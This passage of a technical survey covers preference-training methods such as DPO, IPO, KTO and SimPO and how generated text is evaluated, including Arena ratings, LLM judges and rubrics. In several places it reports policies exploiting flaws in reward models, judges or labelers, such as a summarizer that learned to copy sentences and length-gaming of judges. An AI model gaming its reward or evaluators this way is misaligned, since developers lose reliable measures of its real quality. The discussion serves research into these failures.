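
This is the same loss that developers use for reward models, with β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. It is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to generate the response, and negative when it is less likely. The policy therefore also serves as a reward model, and researchers can check the calibration of its predictions about which response in a pair people prefer, as they do for a separate reward model.

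The policy predicts that 73% of labelers will choose the better summary when its implicit reward for that summary is 1.0 higher than for the other. With β = 0.1, the ratio between the two summaries' probabilities must grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, to produce this difference. If each summary has 40 tokens, the ratio grows this much when the better summary's tokens become only about 13% more likely on average and the other's about 12% less likely.

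As in reward-model training, a label causes a larger update if the model gave it a low probability. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO takes less compute than PPO because it needs no sampling during training, no critic and no separate reward model. In early tests on Reddit summaries with a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The comparison on dialogue was weaker because Rafailov and colleagues couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model without fine-tuning, so they used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO. Zeng and colleagues cite a later comparison on Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%,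 with the rest tied.

DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum in theory, but not always on a finite dataset. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The reference model generates the first two with equal probability and never generates the third. In every pair in the data, the first response beats the second. Training with a reward model and a KL penalty puts all the probability on the first response. But the DPO loss is just as low for a policy that splits its probability between the first and third responses, even though the data gives no reason to generate the third. This is because the loss is minimized whenever the second response is vanishingly rare compared with the first.

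### Why the preferred response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. It falls if the preferred response becomes more likely, but also if both responses become less likely and the rejected one drops faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability.

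The cause is that one network produces both probabilities. Let s_A be the direction in the network's parameters that raises log π(A | x) fastest, and s_B the same for B. A DPO update moves along s_A − s_B. As Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show, the log probability of A then changes at a rate proportional to

‖s_A‖² − s_A · s_B

The first term is the effect on A of training to make A likelier. The second is the effect on A of training to make B less likely, which is large when the responses are so similar that changes that make one likelier also make the other likelier. Suppose that s_A has length 1, s_B has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The rate is then 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 for A and 1.6 − 4 = −2.4 for B. Both become less likely, while the gap between them grows and the loss keeps falling.

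When training lowers the probability of the preferred response, other responses become more likely, and these can include ones with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They attribute this to the update following the difference between the two words' internal vectors. Because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, subtracting one vector from the other removes the negation, and what remains can point toward unrelated or opposite words.

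The same thing can happen with full responses. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

Pairs of similar responses are common in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes this partly to how developers build preference datasets, for example by collecting several language models' answers to the same prompt. It also found displacement on test data, as well as on the training pairs. But Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall in the probability of the chosen answers when they trained on fresh samples for mathematics problems. Displacement may also be harmless, for instance if the probability moves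 to a paraphrase of the preferred response.

The DPO loss constrains only the differences between implicit rewards, so their absolute levels can drift. Cal-DPO, a recalibrated version of DPO, is designed to prevent this drift.

### IPO, KTO and SimPO

Many variants of DPO keep its basic setup and change the loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses the case in which all the labels on a pair agree, so the difference between the two responses' Bradley–Terry scores can grow without limit. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the policy's probability of writing the rejected response approaches zero, and the KL penalty can't prevent this, however large β is.

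IPO replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats one from a fixed policy, which can't exceed 1. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the loss on a pair is then

(log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)] − 1/(2β))²

The squared error gives the policy a finite target. For the two equally likely summaries and unanimous labelers, IPO stops when the better summary's probability reaches 62% with β = 1, or 99.3% with β = 0.1. If 73% of labelers prefer that summary, the opposing labels partly cancel, and IPO with β = 0.1 stops at 91%, while DPO with the same β would go above 99.9%.

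*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO's uniform target amplifies the training signal on pairs that are nearly tied and dampens it on pairs with a clear winner. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO also controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. Razin and colleagues observed likelihood displacement with both IPO and DPO.

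Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single responses labeled good or bad, such as by a user clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, and doesn't need pairs (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *KTO*). Such labels are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

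KTO's measure of a response is log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and the reference point z₀ is the average of that quantity over the policy's own responses, which is the KL divergence. The value of a response is

λ_D × σ(β × (log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − z₀)) if its label is good, and

λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)])) if its label is bad.

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad examples count. *MR-Align* (2025) gives the loss as the average of λ minus the value. The logistic function flattens at both ends, so an example far above or below the reference point has little effect.

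Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even when they made its training data by splitting DPO's pairs into separate examples. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. They also tested an offline version of PPO with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one, and it did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. So a reward can be useful without precisely measuring how strong preferences are, at least for smaller models trained on a fixed dataset. But KTO's loss, unlike DPO's, doesn't tie the difference between two implicit rewards to the share of people who would choose each response.

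SimPO changes the reward itself. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers designed it to reduce length bias. It uses no reference model and divides each response's log probability by its length in tokens, written |A| and |B|:

−log σ((β/|A|) × log π(A | x) − (β/|B|) × log π(B | x) − γ)

A long response has a low total probability even if each of its tokens is easy to predict, and dividing by length corrects for this. The target margin γ is the amount by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected response's. Removing the reference model and adding the margin both weaken the connection to the original objective, because without a reference model the loss has no KL penalty, and with the margin the score difference no longer matches the log odds of a labeler's choice.

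### Fresh samples or a fixed dataset

Standard DPO is offline, meaning it trains on responses collected beforehand. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are online, because they score new responses from the policy as it changes. DPO can also run online if the policy generates new responses and a reward model picks the best and worst to form a pair. Iterative or semi-online training is in between, because the policy generates new responses only periodically.

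*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* compares these options. Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how many updates passed before the policy generated new responses. They trained some models on mathematics problems, using a program to check answers, and others on real user requests, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model to score responses. The table shows the accuracy of the models trained on mathematics on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and the scores of the models trained on user requests on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, where GPT-4 models judge the responses.

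| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new samples every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Fresh samples mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. On mathematics, DPO with new samples only every 100 updates scored 58.9, matching fully online training. This helps developers because large batches of responses are easier to generate in parallel.

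The scores on user requests call for some caution, since responses got longer during online training, probably because the reward model scores longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to limit this by using a length-adjusted reward to choose among saved versions of the model, and the AlpacaEval score also corrects for length. Training only on user requests also lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both kinds of task at once raised it to 57.3 and kept the gains on user requests.

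Fresh samples may have an advantage because they cover responses that a fixed dataset lacks. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes learning only from comparisons already collected as a structural weakness of offline methods. If the policy develops a new fault during training, no pair in the dataset will correct it. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 summarization experiment, in which labelers kept judging new responses, had also suggested that fresh samples help.

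Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that the separate reward model is also part of the explanation. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue prompts, with a larger reward model standing in for human taste as both labeler and judge. Iterative DPO won 72.7% of comparisons on average, and offline DPO won 63.3%. Both methods started from the same labels, and a reward model fitted to those labels can't contain more information about preferences than they do, so iterative DPO must have made better use of them.

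On held-out pairs, Zhang and colleagues found that the separate reward model's probabilities were closer to the true ones than those implied by the DPO policy. The reward model was also better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 responses. A further test suggests that the DPO policy did worse because it fits noise more easily. Given randomly flipped labels, it could memorize all of them, while a reward model of the same size could not. A policy has to assign a probability to every token, which gives it far more ways to fit noise than a reward model that outputs one number.

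The researchers' own method, DP3O, keeps the fixed dataset but trains the policy partly on the reward model's probabilities instead of on the labels alone. If the reward model gives the chosen summary a 73% chance, the policy's target moves from 100% toward 73%. This raised offline DPO's average win rate to 68.0%. Smoothing every label by the same amount lowered it to between 54.7% and 58.3%, so the benefit came from distinguishing strong preferences from weak ones.

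Iterative training depends heavily on the quality of the reward model. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, iterative DPO had a higher win rate than offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. When they flipped 45%, which leaves the labels barely better than random, iterative DPO's win rate fell to 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for offline DPO and 39.9% for DP3O, the best result. Iterative DPO repeatedly trains on the responses the reward model scores highest and lowest, and treats that ranking as certain, so the reward model's errors accumulate. Real labels are rarely this noisy, but a reward model could be similarly unreliable on prompts or styles absent from its training data.

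### What developers say they use

In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues called DPO and GRPO the "gold standard" for this stage of training. DPO spread quickly after 2023 because it was simple to run, and they name Mistral AI as an early adopter. GRPO became popular through reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented example. According to Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek first trained it with GRPO and rewards from programs that checked answers to mathematics and coding problems. A version trained only on these rewards reasoned well but wrote poorly, for example by mixing languages, so DeepSeek later added supervised fine-tuning and preference-based training to improve the writing.

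The reports on DeepSeek-V4 and Grok 4.20 also describe reinforcement learning, which suggests that leading developers favor online methods. For most commercial models, though, outsiders don't know which algorithm the developer used, how large β was, or whether it divided the rewards by their standard deviation, so they can't tell how much an error in the scale of a reward model's scores would have changed the finished model.

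## How the quality of generated text is measured

To tell whether preference training has worked, developers need a measure of quality other than the score the training optimized. They compare generated texts with human-written references, ask people or language models which of two texts is better, and check narrower qualities such as accuracy and variety.

### Word overlap with a reference

ROUGE and BLEU compare a generated text with at least one human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts the words the two texts share. Dividing the count by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the generated text gives precision. The usual score is the harmonic mean of the two, often multiplied by 100. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighboring words.

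Suppose the reference summary of the beach post is "He is nervous about his first date tomorrow." A model writes "Tomorrow the poster goes out with a girl for the first time and feels anxious." This is a good summary, but it shares only "first" and "tomorrow" with the reference. Recall is 2/8 and precision is 2/15, so ROUGE-1 is 17. The two sentences share no pair of neighboring words, so ROUGE-2 is 0. A summary that says "He is nervous about his last date tomorrow" gets the most important fact wrong but scores 88 on ROUGE-1 and 71 on ROUGE-2.

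BLEU uses precision only. It calculates what share of the generated text's single words, word pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference, multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. It also lowers the score of a text shorter than the reference, since otherwise a model could score well by writing only a few safe words. For the "last date" summary the shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, which gives a BLEU score of 59. The good summary gets 0. BLEU is meant for whole test sets, where it pools the counts from many sentences, so a zero on one sentence means little. But pooling doesn't help a model that consistently words things differently from the references.

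BLEU and ROUGE scores are easy to compute and reproducible, and they are still widely used. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists BLEU as a standard metric for translation and ROUGE for summarization, while work on following instructions mostly reports win rates.

### Blind comparison by people

In a blind comparison, a person reads a prompt and two responses without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one. This method requires no reference text. Researchers randomize the order of the responses so that neither model benefits from coming first. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, usually with a tie counting as half a win.

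A win rate depends on the opponent and the prompts. It doesn't measure how much better one model is than another, so a model that is slightly better on most prompts can have the same win rate as one that is much better on most prompts. Estimating a win rate precisely also takes many comparisons. With 100 comparisons, a measured win rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 70%. With 1,000, the range is about 57% to 63%.

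Training the same model twice can give different results, and collecting more human votes on one copy can't measure that variation. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off some of their human evaluations because randomness between training runs was the largest source of variance and they had no estimate of it.

### Turning votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, gives each model a single rating, so that a hundred models don't need 4,950 separate win rates to compare every pair. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models, then votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Arena reported more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

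Arena first used Elo ratings. In chess, a player's rating changes after each game in proportion to the result minus the predicted chance of winning, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. This suits chess players, whose strength changes. A fixed version of a language model doesn't improve between votes, so it makes more sense to fit all the votes at once, and Chiang and colleagues switched to the Bradley–Terry model because it gives better statistical estimates. The formula is the one used for reward models, except that each model gets a score instead of each response:

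P(model A beats model B) = σ(ξ_A − ξ_B)

The fit is again a logistic regression. It gives more weight to votes on pairs that the platform rarely showed, so that the ratings don't depend on how often it showed each pair. Arena then converts the scores to a scale like Elo's, where a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one.

Gaps at the top of the leaderboard are small on this scale. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the text ratings for mid-October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1525 ± 9, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1507 ± 8. With an 18-point gap, voters would prefer Gemini's answer about 53% of the time. The tenth-place model had 1494, so Gemini would beat it only about 54% of the time. Chiang and colleagues rank a model by counting how many others have an interval entirely above its own and adding one. Their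 rule, applied to these rounded figures, puts the next seven models joint second behind Gemini.

### What Arena ratings can miss

Voters respond to presentation as well as content. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the regression:

log odds that A wins = ξ_A − ξ_B + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The regression has one such term for length and one each for the number of headers, bold passages and lists. It estimates each γ from the votes, and the resulting ratings are estimates of how the models would compare if their styles matched. The length term divides the difference in length by the combined length, so a 20-token difference barely counts between responses of 520 and 500 tokens but counts a lot between responses of 40 and 20. Length had by far the largest effect. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini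 and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

Style control can also overcorrect. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that may be both longer and better because it shows its reasoning. The regression can't determine how much of that advantage is due to length. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

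Developers can also optimize for the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%.

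LMArena, which operates the platform, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimated that picking the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this benefit shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The 11-point figure is plausible if the benefit comes only from luck, because a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated a little over two standard errors too high. LMArena also pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge, so the training experiment didn't measure human votes.

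Selection can also exploit real differences between versions, as well as luck. If the versions differ, the winner is the one that Arena's voters like most, and new votes will confirm that preference without showing that the version is better for anything else. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Llama 4 version that Meta entered was customized for human preference, and LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Several of Singh's coauthors work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service now earns about $100 million a year.

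Arena has accepted some of the criticisms. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers can still test several unreleased versions and withdraw them. But Arena now marks a score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the model's release, and it lists the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that the site had silently retired 205 of its 243 public models, while its official list of retired models had only 47 entries. Retirement matters because Bradley–Terry ratings use shared opponents to compare models that never met. If visitors' prompts change after a model leaves, its rating is based on different prompts from those given to newer models.

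Voters' standards change too. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and averaged 17% over the whole period. Among the 24,508 voters they could follow for at least a month, the rise was 1.9 points a month, so changes in who voted don't explain it. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change.

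This supports using comparisons instead of grades, at least when the data spans a long period. It may also be a problem for methods such as KTO that train on thumbs up or thumbs down, because a response that earned a thumbs up in 2023 might not have earned one a year later. Chen, Zheng and Zhu removed most of the drift by estimating each month's shift from other models that had not changed.

### Language models as judges

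Collecting human votes on every version of a model during development is too slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge instead. AlpacaEval, for example, has 805 fixed instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, respond to each one. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

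LLM judges agree with people fairly well. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that, excluding ties, GPT-4 matched human votes on 85% of pairs of answers, while people matched one another on 81%. But a judge that agrees with people on most pairs can still have biases that a developer can exploit.

Language models used as judges can be biased toward the first response they see. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two answers to the same question and showed them to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and chose whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude v1 was consistent in only 24%. This was a hard test because the answers were similar in quality. Randomizing the order keeps the bias from favoring either model, but it still pulls win rates toward 50%. If a judge picks the first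 answer blindly in 30% of cases, a model that deserves to win 70% of comparisons will win 64%. Judging each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties at least shows how large the bias is.

Human judges can be biased too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that, in one type of comparison Arena introduced in 2026, voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for both biases by adding terms to the regression, as it does for style.

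LLM judges also tend to prefer their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from that of other models and people with some accuracy. Fine-tuning models to do this better increased their preference for their own text in proportion. Some of the preference could be deserved, since a strong judge may write better responses. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies couldn't settle this because they relied mostly on subjective tasks. Another way to investigate it is to compare judges with human voters. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer those responses. Quality alone can't easily explain this difference unless the voters are missing a great deal.

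Length bias is the best-measured bias and the easiest to exploit. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the same models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible, and compared the results with the models' standard responses. The table shows the win rates before and after correcting for length.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Concise, corrected | Standard, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
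|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

To compute the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. The log odds that the tested model wins are the sum of three terms:

(model's strength − baseline's strength) + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (effect of the instruction's difficulty)

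The tanh function levels off, so making a very long response even longer adds little to the length term. Setting this term to zero after fitting gives a win probability for each instruction, and the average of these is the corrected win rate. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, the length coefficient φ is 0.8, and the model's responses are one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which gives an uncorrected win rate of 65% and a corrected one of 50%.

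A developer could also game the method by cutting responses short wherever the model does badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and remove them. Dubois and colleagues penalize large values of φ to make this harder.

The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This improvement is encouraging but not decisive, because its p-value was 0.07 and Arena's voters favor long answers. The estimate is also less reliable for a model whose responses are all about the same length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the method needs both long and short responses from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

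A judge's probabilities can also be wrong without any of these biases. If it gives a 90% probability to responses that 60% of people prefer, it may rank two models correctly and still greatly exaggerate the difference between them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that such miscalibration biases win rates and reported improvements.

### Rubrics and fact-checking

A win rate doesn't show why a model won or lost, so developers also test models with rubrics like DEEPRUBRIC's. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Criteria that describe harmful content carry negative points. A language model checks which criteria each response meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

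Rubrics are good for helping judges catch omissions that a casual reader would overlook, such as a missing warning to see a doctor. But a good idea that isn't on the rubric earns no credit, and a response can meet every criterion and still be tedious to read. The judge can also still make errors, although the answer to a narrow question such as "does it mention the dosage?" depends less on the judge's taste than a choice of which response is better.

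Checking facts in a long answer takes more work, since one answer may contain both true and false statements. Arena introduced a large-scale system for this in July 2026. It splits each answer into individual claims and keeps those that can be verified on the web. Search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these probabilities to match a set of human-checked claims. The answer with the higher average probability wins the comparison, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win. By default, these results make up 25% of the combined rating and human votes make up 75%.

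Among 1.3 million claims from text conversations, 87% were true. Answers with one checkable claim often have several. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the real share is likely lower.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much people liked a model and how factual it was. Most of the models that voters rated highest lost points when factuality counted for more of the score. A long, detailed answer can win votes because it looks thorough, even when the extra detail includes errors that voters don't notice.

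The factuality score treats a wrong birth date and a wrong drug dosage alike. It can also be raised without fixing errors. An answer with four true claims and one false one scores 80%, and adding five obvious truths raises that to 90%. An answer with no checkable claims can't lose on factuality, and it beats one whose claims are mostly false. Arena therefore combines factuality with human votes, since voters mark down unhelpful answers.

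### Creative writing and diversity

Fact-checking is no use for fiction, and Arena's system skips statements about invented characters. Early tests of creative writing were narrow. Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 write 24-token continuations of book excerpts, which are too short to show whether a model can sustain a plot. Labelers chose the continuation that was more positive or more descriptive.

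Chakrabarty and colleagues designed a more demanding test in *Art or Artifice?* (2023), with 14 yes-or-no questions about a complete story, covering things like originality and character development. Ten experienced writers applied it to 48 stories, and those by professional authors passed on three to ten times as many questions as those by language models. The models were from 2023, and newer ones are much better. When language models answered the same questions about the stories, none of their assessments correlated positively with the experts'.

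Automated tests have become common because expert readers are expensive. The 2025 version of EQ-Bench's creative-writing leaderboard, for example, used a Claude model as its judge. Today's judge models are much stronger than those of 2023, but a rating from such a test still mostly measures one model's preferences until somebody checks it against the judgments of experienced readers.

Comparing single texts doesn't reveal repetition across texts. A model that writes the same excellent story for every story request may win every comparison. To measure diversity, researchers sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them with one another.

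The simplest measures of diversity count words. Distinct-2 divides the number of different pairs of adjacent words by the total number of pairs. For the openings "Ada opened the door", "Ada opened the window" and "Ada opened the gate", 5 of the 9 pairs are different, so distinct-2 is 0.56. Self-BLEU scores each response with the others as references, so a high score means low diversity. Like ordinary BLEU, both measures compare wording rather than meaning, so three paraphrases of one idea can look diverse.

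Other measures are meant to compare meanings. One converts each response into a vector with a language model and averages the distances between the vectors. *NoveltyBench* (2025) samples several responses and uses a classifier to group those that a user would consider equivalent. The number of groups is easy to interpret. If ten requests for a story yield only two groups, asking again will rarely produce a meaningfully different story.

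Diversity isn't good in itself, since random words would score very highly on distinct-2. Researchers therefore need to report it alongside quality. They also need to sample all models with the same settings, because more random sampling raises diversity without changing the model.

### Why the training signal can't be the only test

A policy's score from the reward model used to train it can rise because the text got better or because the policy learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. Similarly, the summarizer trained on ROUGE scored well while writing fragments.

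Evaluation by the labelers who supplied the training data is better than evaluation by the reward model, because the labelers can reject a text that the model wrongly scores highly. But it doesn't catch the labelers' own mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous". They explained that it shows the training fitted the labelers' judgments, but not that those judgments capture what the researchers care about, and that training rewards the policy for exploiting quirks in how the labelers work.

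Ziegler and colleagues' summarization policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, skipping irrelevant introductions. Labelers significantly preferred its summaries to ones written by people, but did not significantly prefer them to the article's first three sentences. Labelers had been instructed to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. A second evaluation by the same labelers would have had the same bias toward copying.

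The same applies when one language model, or two closely related ones, both provide the training reward and judge the output. An experiment can avoid this by treating one reward model's preferences as the ground truth, as Zhang and colleagues did when they used a larger reward model as both labeler and judge. This shows how well a method recovers a known preference, but not whether people would like the result. To find that out, developers need judges who had no part in the training, and checks that don't depend on anyone's preferences, such as fact-checking.

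## What preference training has done to generated text

People usually prefer text from preference-trained models to text from the same models without this training, sometimes by a wide margin. Many of the most detailed human evaluations date from 2019 to 2022, when models were far weaker than today's. These evaluations are therefore better evidence of what the training changes than of how well current models write.

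### Style and summaries, 2019 to 2022

Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue book excerpts in a happy or vividly descriptive style, then showed continuations of 1,024 new excerpts to three labelers each. A majority of the labelers preferred the trained model's continuation to the untrained model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. In one excerpt, the characters walk up to the counter at a police station. The untrained model continued with "Hello, can I help you?", while in the trained model's version the constable stood up and smiled, "obviously pleased to see them."

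The source of the reward mattered more than the number of comparisons. Using 20,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 made little difference, but 77% of the time labelers preferred the model trained on human comparisons to one whose reward came from a classifier of positive and negative Amazon reviews.

Summarization took 60,000 labels, and the results were less convincing. The model, which the researchers called a "smart copier", beat human-written summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but lost to the first three sentences of the source on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. On Reddit, it started with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi".

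Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 from each dataset for the model before fine-tuning. A model that had supervised fine-tuning before the preference training copied far less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. Labelers preferred the summaries from the model that copied more on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. They had good reason to prefer copied sentences to bad paraphrases, but this doesn't explain why they also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people.

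The paper's introduction gives a 71% win rate on Reddit posts for collecting labels throughout training, but its results table gives 64% on Reddit posts and 65% on news. These figures are imprecise because training runs vary a lot. For example, the model trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 on 60% of the Reddit posts.

Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers more closely, and the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The labelers compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries the posters wrote. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model with preference training 61% of the time, but preferred those from a model ten times as large with only supervised fine-tuning 43% of the time. Labelers also graded summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top overall grade to 45% of the summaries from a preference-trained 6.7-billion-parameter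 model, compared with 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size and 23% of those the posters wrote.

The improvement carried over to news articles, which the 6.7-billion-parameter model summarized almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, despite having no training on news itself. However, the advantage of preference training over supervised fine-tuning may come partly from better data, and not from the use of comparisons. Labelers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and the researchers couldn't afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations.

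*Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes an experiment in which policies were trained against an earlier version of its reward model with different KL penalties. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that labelers liked less.

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) used far fewer labels, fitting a reward model to crowdworkers' choices on 417 pairs of sentences. The task was CommonGen, in which a model has to write a sensible sentence that uses a given set of concepts. They trained one policy on this reward and another on METEOR, an automatic score that compares a sentence with human-written references. Crowdworkers preferred the first policy's sentence in 682 cases and the second's in 587, or 54% to 46%.

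This small but statistically significant difference is an advantage over an automatic reward, not over supervised fine-tuning. In the same paper, adding reinforcement learning on automatic scores to supervised fine-tuning raised those scores on CommonGen but did not improve human ratings.

### Instructions and conversation, 2022

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labelers preferred its 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3, a pretrained model of the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred InstructGPT's 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3.

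InstructGPT's gains over GPT-3 include the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Its 73% win rate against a model with only supervised fine-tuning is a better measure of what preference training added. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model hadn't simply learned the quirks of a few individuals.

On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

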